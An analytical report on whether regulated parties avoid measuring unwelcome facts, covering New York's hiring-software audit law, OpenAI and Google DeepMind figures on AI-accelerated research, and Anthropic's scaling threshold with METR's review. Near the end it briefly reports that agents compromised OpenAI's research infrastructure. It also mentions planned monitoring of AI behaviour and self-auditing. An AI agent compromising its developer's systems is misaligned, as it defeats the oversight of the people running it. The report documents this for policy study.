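The law covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for a job or promotion in the city, if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection limits that condition to three situations: the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. The law still applies to software that only screens candidates at an early stage.

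The auditor can't have helped to build or use the software, or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates a selection rate, which is the share of the group's applicants that the software moves forward. The auditor then compares the groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

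*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 50 and 40 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. If the software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

An employer must post a summary of its latest audit on the jobs section of its website. It must also tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, from which Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. They add that the law doesn't specify whether each tool, applicant or job posting counts as a separate violation.

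The law sets no minimum ratio. According to the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer doesn't have to take any specific action after a bad audit, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### A search of 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students to act like job seekers and look for audits and notices. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

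The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other employers. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

The researchers couldn't call a missing audit a violation. An employer with no visible audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have posted the audit where nobody could find it, or be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but not the ones that break the law.

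They then emailed the employers through Consumer Reports, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them, two supplied audits, and one said it had chosen not to use the software for jobs in the city.

### How employers can leave the law's scope

An employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge that decision. The law applies if, for example, an employer choosing whom to interview gives the software's score 40 per cent of the weight and gives a written test and a recruiter's rating 30 per cent each. It would stop applying if the employer weighted all three equally and never let the score overrule the others. The software may be just as biased as before, and outsiders can't see the weights.

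Some employers have stretched the definition further. Wright and colleagues found notices in which a company said it did not rely solely on such software, which isn't enough to exempt it from the law. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its software wasn't covered.

Civil society groups had warned the city of this problem. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed 46 public comments on the final draft of the rule. These groups frequently asked the city to remove the words "substantially assist", because employers could use them to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep the words, and the city kept them. Groves and colleagues also interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, some of whom said vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrower definition.

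The narrow scope gives employers a reason to rely less on software, which could be good if the software is biased. But the city couldn't tell whether this had happened without knowing how each employer makes its hiring decisions.

In the earlier inequality for AI developers, U is the burden on a developer that doesn't measure. Local Law 144 was supposed to make U large for employers. But an employer that declares itself exempt pays no penalty unless someone proves it wrong, so its U is close to zero and measuring is voluntary again.

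### Why an employer might not want the ratio

Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators have long treated an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice may be discriminatory, even if nobody intended it. This is a rule of thumb, and a low ratio doesn't settle a case. But an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 gives rejected applicants a statistic they would otherwise struggle to obtain. Local Law 144 doesn't protect the employer from lawsuits in return, so Wagner's penalty for knowledge applies.

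Wright and colleagues suggest that a lawyer might therefore consider breaking the city's law less risky than publishing a bad audit. They point out that discrimination cases can cost far more than the city's fines. But the federal settlement they cite, over software that automatically rejected older applicants, was for $365,000, less than the maximum fine for a year, $547,500. This reasoning makes most sense if the city is unlikely to collect. If the chance of having to pay is one per cent, the expected cost of that fine is about $5,500.

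There is better evidence that employers withheld audit results they already had than that they chose strategic ignorance. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of software covered by the law and then declined to post the results. Wright and colleagues also describe an employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although the employer may have stopped using the software.

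One auditor described clients who had not collected data on ethnicity or gender because it was sensitive, and who wrongly concluded that their software could not be biased. They may have been sincere about the sensitivity, but without the data they could not calculate the ratio.

Employers' legal risk has changed since 2024. In a June 2026 memo, federal officials argued that enforcement based on unequal outcomes contradicts federal discrimination law (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). Employers may now worry less about federal regulators, but they still face private lawsuits and state law. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*).

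Connecticut, by contrast, will require employers to tell people when they use hiring software, starting in October 2027, but won't require them to audit it. If someone sues for discrimination, the court may consider the employer's efforts to test for bias. That gives employers a reason to test, although a test that finds bias could still hurt them if they don't correct it.

### The Comptroller's review

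The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, concluded in a December 2025 review that the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 was ineffective. Reviewers interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, rechecked some of its work and phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints.

The department relied mostly on complaints. It received only two in two years, according to a technology company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. One reason may be that rejected applicants have little way of knowing that software caused the rejection. Another is that complaints were misdirected. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*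 adds that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, involving issues such as the auditor's independence and the data used. All 32 companies had published an audit, so checking them more carefully would not have revealed a company that had wrongly declared itself exempt.

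The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It would have little such evidence even if non-compliance were widespread, because a missing audit doesn't prove non-compliance and the city mostly waits for complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to handle complaints properly and examine audits more thoroughly. It declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up ways of finding violations that nobody had complained about.

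The city has since become better equipped to investigate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the City Council also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

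### What the published audits contain

The best defence of the law is that it has produced measurements, including some unflattering ones. Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024, and 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. That share should have been far lower if employers published only favourable results.

This seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspected that employers were holding back bad audits, partly because auditors had said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, broke the four-fifths rule. But most of the apparent conflict could come from counting ratios in one study and audits in the other, since one audit contains many ratios. The city's worked example has 23. If 2.3 per cent of ratios were low and scattered at random, about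 four in ten audits of that size would include at least one low ratio.

Some of the low ratios probably mean little. In the city's example, the software selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

High ratios can be just as misleading. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Where an audit gave the number of these applicants, Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much they could change the results. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28 per cent if these applicants resembled the others.

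The prescribed formula can also miss bias that matters. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43. The law doesn't require the auditor to calculate the second ratio.

Employers may pool their data with other companies that use the same software, so an audit can contain very little about the employer that posts it. Employers with too few real applicants may use test data instead. One audit used scores from a random number generator, so it could not measure how the software treats people.

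Even a flawed audit can be useful inside a company. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had led clients to document their software and discuss how they used it. One said that clients first insisted they had supplied the wrong data and eventually accepted the result, which the auditor compared to the stages of grief. Another called the law "the first pancake", which always turns out badly but has to be made before the others. These auditors sell the service and so have a reason to praise it, but an audit does at least show employers their results, even if they dispute them.

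### Scope, detection and penalties

Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. An employer could not then avoid the law by changing how much weight it gives the score. The EU's chemicals regulation has a similar advantage because it relies on how many tonnes a company makes, which a regulator can check more easily than how managers reach decisions.

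Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the city before using the software. Registration would make audits easy to find, but an employer that considered itself exempt still wouldn't register. The city could address this by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed explanation of why it doesn't need one. Inspectors could then check a sample of the claimed exemptions, and the city could penalize false explanations separately.

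The penalty also has to be large enough to deter employers that might not be caught. Suppose an employer sees a 30 per cent chance that an audit will go badly, and expects a bad one to cost it $1 million in lawsuits. Publishing would then cost it $300,000 on average. Even with a maximum fine of $547,500, this employer would save money by complying only if the city caught more than half of the employers that didn't publish. The city could instead bar the use of published audits in lawsuits, but that would take evidence away from people the software had treated unfairly.

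Failures to file should be easier to detect among AI developers than among New York's many thousands of employers. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a regulator would notice if one of them filed nothing. A developer might still claim that a rule on automated research does not apply to it because AI merely assists its researchers. The protocol could prevent this by covering every developer above a fixed level of computing power, however it described its use of AI.

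## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: measuring without being required to

In 2026 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published figures on how much of their own research AI now carries out. No law required them to, so the figures are some evidence against the worry that developers would rather not know. The strength of that evidence depends on what the companies measured and what they stood to lose from the answer.

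### What OpenAI counted in September

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on September 6, describes how the company's researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with some independence. Fortune (2026) called it an unusually granular picture of how far a leading developer had automated its research.

| Measure | What OpenAI reported | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
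| Agent use per researcher, at the prices customers pay | More than $600 a day for the median researcher and more than $7,000 at the 90th percentile | By-product |
| Agent running time | 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday | By-product |
| Experiments per active experimenter | In August, the highest since tracking began in January 2025 | By-product |
| Posts asking colleagues for technical help | Falling | By-product |
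| Kinds of work given to agents | Every kind up since January, but very little high-level planning | Deliberate |
| Success on researchers' tasks | Generally rising from January to July | Deliberate |
| Human interventions | At least one in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | Deliberate |

OpenAI needs most of the by-product data to manage its computing, but the deliberate measurements took more effort. OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a list of AI research tasks from Epoch AI, a research group, and had an AI system judge whether the agents had done what researchers asked. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If agents fail more often on those tasks, the true success rate is lower than the published one.

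The posts asking for help show what a company can learn from records it already has. OpenAI knew of no other staff-run channel that the missing questions had moved to. Several teams also noticed fewer people at their troubleshooting sessions, and one team stopped holding them, so agents had apparently relieved a real bottleneck.

OpenAI warned that the overall pace of progress would probably rise less than these measures. As agents take over some tasks, researchers spend more of their time on the tasks agents do badly, and those tasks delay the rest of the work. Computing power also limits progress. OpenAI had much more computing power in 2026, which may explain part of the rise in experiments.

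The figure of 3.1 agent workdays is especially easy to misread. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that it measures running time and doesn't mean that research goes three times as fast. To calculate the speedup from running time, OpenAI would have to know how much an agent's hour is worth compared with a researcher's. If the two were worth the same, the company would have 4.1 times its human labour, and research would go about twice as fast by the square-root formula from Cotra's calculation. If an agent's hour were worth a tenth as much, research would go only 1.14 times as fast.

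OpenAI did not publish an estimate of its labour uplift, its capability acceleration or the speedup of its algorithmic research. It also did not compare researchers who used agents with those who did not. It wrote only that its findings fitted a common impression among staff that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress". Under a knowledge trigger set at a doubling of progress, OpenAI could have published everything in the table and truthfully said that it had not found a doubling.

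However, OpenAI asked for a stricter rule that would require it and other companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, a position from its own policy blueprint. A company that hoped to remain ignorant would have little reason to ask for this, unless it expected to choose the measures.

### The November report

OpenAI published a second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026) on November 18, this one subtitled *The jagged frontier*. It divides its measures into three groups. The inputs are the agents' work, its cost relative to human labour, and how researchers divide their time. The process measures cover research activity and what researchers think of using AI. The outputs are lines of code changed, experiments, and OpenAI ECI, a capability index named after the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

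The capability index is the important addition because it tracks the models themselves, and more code and experiments don't necessarily produce better models. OpenAI could use the index to calculate its capability acceleration. The index alone can't show how much of the change is due to AI, but it is much closer than agent workdays to a measure that a law could use.

The main results were uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. The heaviest users used up to $23,000 worth of computing a day. OpenAI concluded that humans were still central to AI development.

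These results bear on an earlier OpenAI announcement. In autumn 2025 the company set itself the goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and in its September report it said it had succeeded. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction matters a great deal if agents can finish fewer than half of much shorter tasks alone. Setting a public goal gives a company a reason to measure its progress, but also to choose a measure that will show success.

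### Google DeepMind's account

Google released its Gemini 4 Argon model on October 13, 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, meaning that the whole process of developing AI has not sped up much. It also finds that AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved.

As evidence for the first finding, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

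The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives the same report's figures for the second finding. AI writes over 75 per cent of the lab's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement (around the 75 per cent level) rose from about 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September. Yet about 88 per cent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

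AI's involvement in code therefore roughly doubled in five months while the index continued at its old pace. This is good evidence that a company can hand much of its coding to AI without a matching rise in progress. It is weaker evidence that no acceleration is happening, because research done in September may not improve a released model until the following year. Argon's high score could also be an early sign of acceleration. Google's explanation may be correct, but outsiders would need its computing figures to check it, and Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic found that estimates of AI's share of an acceleration can depend heavily on how extra computing is treated.

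Google also had a reason to prefer this answer. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists machine learning research among the four areas of severe risk that Google's voluntary safety policy covers. The policy sets critical levels for models that accelerate or automate AI research, so a finding of significant acceleration would have raised the question of whether Google needed stronger safeguards. This incentive doesn't make Google's answer wrong, but Google was assessing its own model.

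### Whether the interview contradicts the report

On November 29 the Financial Times published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality and faster release of the Gemini 4 models. He did not claim that the process runs without people.

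Six weeks earlier, Google had reported no significant acceleration. The two statements sound contradictory, but they can both be true, because they compare progress with different things. Suppose the capability index normally rises by 10 points a year. Researchers have already found the easy ideas, so without AI it would rise by only 7 this year. With AI it rises by 10 again. AI then accounts for 30 per cent of the year's gain, which anyone could fairly call a major factor, and the index still hasn't accelerated. (These numbers are invented.)

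A law would have to specify which of the two comparisons to use. In this example, progress is as fast as in the previous year, but 1.4 times as fast as it would have been without AI. The second comparison is much harder to make because nobody can observe the same year without AI.

The faster releases don't contradict the report either. Google launched four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) between October 13 and November 18, but Faisal describes them as variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth. A company can release more versions of a model without improving its best one faster. The other three also came out after Argon, so Kavukcuoglu may have had newer evidence, though six weeks is a short time for the pace of research to change.

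The explanations for the gains are harder to reconcile. In October Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to computing and investment, and in November its chief gave self-improvement a large part of the credit for the whole series. All of these may have contributed, but readers of the safety report and readers of the interview would get quite different ideas of how much AI matters to Google's progress. Only an estimate of what Google would have achieved without AI could fully reconcile the two accounts.

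### Why a developer measures without a rule

The most ordinary motive for measuring is planning. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International. The company may need more chips if agents let researchers think up and code many more experiments, but it may not if the agents mostly produce code that nobody needs. Whoever divides the money between chips and staff has good reason to want an estimate of the speedup.

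Both companies also give safety as a motive. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, and that careful work on the problem starts with measuring what its agents do wrong. Google can't apply its policy without checking whether its models have reached the critical levels.

Figures like these may also help with recruitment, though neither company has said so. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (July 2026) reported that some sources at Google blamed burnout on feeling a step behind competitors. One DeepMind employee said that Google had not made agentic coding a priority. Researchers who can choose where to work probably prefer a lab with good agents, so a lab that has them will want to publicize them.

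Publishing can improve a company's reputation more widely. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used both companies' data to argue that influential forecasts greatly exaggerate what agents can do. One benchmark-based estimate implied that the best AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability. Naam's ratios imply corresponding figures for real work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The true gap may be smaller, because researchers sometimes ask agents for things that can't be done. Naam credited OpenAI with setting the standard for transparency and called Anthropic irresponsible for withholding evidence.

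A developer may also hope to influence future rules. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to encourage public disclosure and help the field agree on how to measure acceleration. The first company to publish has a better chance of its measures becoming the standard. Fortune reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a joint statement in which senior figures at several developers, including OpenAI and Google, asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Some of these people are surely sincere, but a company that expects regulation anyway also has a commercial reason to help design it.

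Few of these motives require the figure a government would want. A manager deciding how many chips to buy can keep the estimate private, and a recruiter only needs something that impresses candidates. The safety motive comes closest to requiring that figure, because a developer needs a sound estimate of the acceleration to know how much time is left to prepare.

### One figure, two audiences

A large speedup may please investors and alarm regulators, so a developer has a reason to exaggerate the figure to investors and play it down to regulators.

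It can often do this without lying, because it has so many measures to choose from. It might tell investors that agents now do three days' work for every human day, and tell a regulator that its capability index has risen at the usual rate. Google's report and Kavukcuoglu's interview differ in roughly this way. There is no evidence that the company planned the difference, and an executive discussing a successful launch will sound more enthusiastic than a safety report. But a company that wanted to give the two audiences different impressions could say much the same things.

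Investors could in principle offset the deterrent effect of a reporting rule by rewarding developers that report a crossing. In the earlier example, a developer with a 40 per cent chance of a crossing gained 25 from measuring but expected to lose 40, because it would lose 100 if it reported a crossing. If the investors' reward were worth 50, the developer's net loss from reporting a crossing would be 50 and its expected loss would fall to 20, so it would measure. At a 90 per cent chance, the expected loss would be 45 and it would still not measure.

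This works only if investors insist on the measured speedup. If they respond just as well to agent workdays or a confident interview, the developer can win them over without measuring anything the law covers, and is back to comparing 25 with 40. Impressive but legally irrelevant figures could therefore reduce what a developer loses by choosing strategic ignorance.

A regulator could use this conflict by requiring developers to report the same measure to regulators and investors. A company that exaggerated the figure could then draw attention from inspectors, while understating it could hurt its share price or next funding round. The two pressures wouldn't cancel exactly, but developers would find it harder to satisfy both audiences by changing the measure for each.

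### What voluntary conduct can't settle

OpenAI and Google measured speedup when a large result would not have brought them a legal penalty or an official restriction, so L was zero. Their conduct is good evidence that the answer was worth more to them than the effort of measuring it, but poor evidence of what they would do if a high figure could bring in inspectors or delay a release. Meta, for example, tightened control over the questions its researchers could study after their work leaked.

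OpenAI has sometimes restricted its own work because of what it discovered. On July 20, 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7 it restricted its Astra model further because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. A developer that always preferred ignorance would not have looked for that evidence, or would have dismissed it.

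In the week after August 7, the computing power allocated to Astra under the restrictions fell by 59.2 per cent in the workloads OpenAI analysed, but researchers ran other models on the freed chips and made up about 85 per cent of the loss. A reporting rule that restricted one model might therefore let much of a company's research continue. It could still delay the company's best product, which may hurt the company more than the lost computing. OpenAI also chose when to impose and lift these restrictions, which it could not do under a legal order.

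Two disclosures also can't establish how common measurement is, because a developer that chose not to measure its speedup would have no results to publish.

The voluntary figures will be more useful as a record from before any strict rule existed. OpenAI has counted experiments since January 2025 and has promised to stay open about its progress even if no rule requires it, as long as it can protect security and proprietary information. If it dropped its capability index or success rates just as a reporting law took effect, outsiders would at least know what had disappeared and when. OpenAI would also struggle to argue that collecting those figures was impractical.

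## Anthropic: a speedup threshold and an outside measurement

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress and lists what the company plans to do at that point. Measuring a large speedup could therefore be to Anthropic's disadvantage, so its conduct near the threshold is a better test of strategic ignorance than the figures OpenAI published, which had no such consequences. The test is imperfect because Anthropic wrote the policy and can change it.

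### How the threshold changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, set the threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. The criteria in earlier versions included whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace at which models improve or the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic settled on the pace of improvement and said the clarification did not significantly change the policy.

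The wording in force since July is longer. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company can meet the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It can also meet the threshold through a "dramatic acceleration", which has four conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
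- That rate is also twice the fastest it has observed without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic illustrates a doubling in the pace of progress with an example in which computing and the efficiency of methods each normally triple in a year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain. If computing still only tripled, methods would have to become 27 times more efficient.

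The new baseline is probably harder to beat. The February wording used a fixed six-year period, while the July wording uses the fastest sustained progress made without much help from AI. To use invented numbers, if a capability index rose by 10 points a year over the fixed period but by 13 in the best later stretch, the threshold would rise from 20 points a year to 26. There is a sensible reason for the change. Under the old wording, a company that had already sped up by spending more money would be partway to the threshold before AI had contributed anything. But Anthropic also has to decide when AI's help became significant, and so which years belong in the baseline.

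Other parts of the wording make the threshold easier to meet. Anthropic only has to find it plausible that AI caused the doubling, and an expected doubling counts as well as one that has already happened.

### What crossing it requires

Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to:

- complete ambitious research projects aimed at protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers
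- keep logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training that departs from its published principles
- systematically assess how its models behave, partly by studying their internal workings and by trying to fool its own auditing methods
- make its internal testers better at getting round its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined
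- publish risk reports on the progress of this work, reviewed by at least one expert and disinterested outsider.

Nothing on the list requires Anthropic to stop a training run, hold back a model or notify a government. Anthropic expects to do everything on the list regardless of what its competitors do. It describes its plans in more detail in a roadmap, whose goals it calls "not hard commitments".

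Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding. A developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that neither attackers backed by a leading state nor its own employees, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic will follow these recommendations only if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too.

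Anthropic's policy keeps L, the burden of reporting a crossing, fairly low because the company had planned to do most of the required work anyway.

### The survey of 16 employees

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, and reasoned that a model that couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic was unlikely to automate research anywhere else. Most of Anthropic's tests for this ability had become too easy for its models, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

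METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, describes the survey in detail. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1 per cent had to tick the same box as one who put it at 45 per cent. All 16 employees could have put the chance at 45 per cent, which is not very low, and the results would have looked just as reassuring.

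Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

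METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. The follow-up could still have skewed the result, because it let Anthropic correct mistakes in only one direction. An employee who misread the question and answered "unlikely" would not have received a message.

The survey's framing may have pushed answers in the same direction. Its title included ASL-4, a safety level from Anthropic's older policy, and staff read at the start that their answers would help decide whether to rule that level out. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR's own trials with programmers had also led it to doubt that people can judge such things accurately, even when the wording is neutral.

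A better survey on the same subject would still have missed a large part of the risk. METR thinks AI could greatly accelerate progress by taking over all the engineering, experiments and analysis, even if it did not replace the people who choose the direction of research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own tests supported this, and the model had been in public use for months with no credible report of it automating a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

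### Whether the weak survey was strategic

A company can avoid learning its speedup by using a weak instrument, and parts of this survey look suspicious. Anthropic could easily have added an answer for "less than 1 per cent" and sent follow-up messages to a few employees who had given the convenient answer.

But Anthropic had other evidence about the pace of its research. It was monitoring its models for signs of acceleration and calculating their scores on a capability index. It shared some of the results with METR, along with the survey questions and an account of the follow-ups, and METR found that the extra material strengthened the case that the risk was low. A company trying not to know probably wouldn't have collected this evidence, or given a reviewer the details that exposed the survey's faults. Their agreement also let Anthropic veto METR's review, but Anthropic allowed METR to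 publish it without redactions.

There is a more ordinary explanation. Under the older policy, the question was whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, so it may have seemed enough to know which side of 50 per cent people were on. A survey was also quick, and the usual tests had stopped working. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic wrote the survey in a hurry for an old rule, got a welcome answer and had little reason to ask again more carefully. That is a kind of motivated thinking, but not a decision to stay ignorant. Records showing that Anthropic rejected a proposal for a finer scale would be evidence of such a decision, but none are public.

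Staff surveys drew criticism again in April, when Anthropic published its employees' estimate of a fourfold productivity gain. Redwood Research suggested that a third party survey or interview employees, managers and leaders instead. By August, METR was doing something close to that.

### METR's measurement

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR to review its data and interview its staff, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. The project took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

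METR received figures on several stages of training, the computing power used in each, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of its speedup, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models, so it mostly analysed measurements that Anthropic had already made.

The main public estimate of the acceleration uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

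The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other defensible ways of analysing the benchmarks widen the range, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says that gap may exist because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, and faster progress on those may not carry over to messier work.

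Outsiders could not have reached this result from released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of public models could reflect a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of internal models make that explanation hard to defend. Including scores from the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

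METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, which would be 0.72 of the 0.9 by which the pace has risen. It thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

Cotra's estimated labour uplift of 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's employees informally report, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Cotra's calculation depends on rough assumptions, and METR's doubts about the February survey apply equally to employees' reports that they work 12 times as fast.

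### What readers can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it, since METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its main conclusions. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, but some of the redactions are hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

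The missing material includes the forecasts for future models, much of the case for crediting AI with the acceleration, and the analysis of what might slow it down. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most alarming finding in the assessment, but readers have to take it largely on trust. They also can't judge whether METR's 80 per cent is more convincing than Tadepalli's estimate of under half.

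This matters more because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts need to see such evidence to know whether they would weigh it the same way. If the redacted pages held one clear measurement, a trustworthy reviewer's account would be nearly as good as the document.

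There are still reasons to trust METR's judgement. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result did not just confirm what they already believed. The result was also less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's own public statement in August. But METR needs a developer's consent for this kind of work, and a developer embarrassed by one review may not agree to another.

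Anthropic redacted the evidence to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable if the evidence describes how to speed up research, because publishing it could worsen the problem METR was measuring. A company protecting valuable trade secrets would give the same reason. Either way, the concern doesn't apply to a regulator that keeps the evidence confidential, and Mowshowitz urged Congress to obtain the full report.

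### Whether Anthropic had already crossed

Anthropic described its position several times between August and November, in system cards (the safety documents that developers publish with new models) and in the document for its share offering.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Acceleration of less than 2 |
| August | Anthropic's private risk report | Figures that imply 1.97, by METR's calculation |
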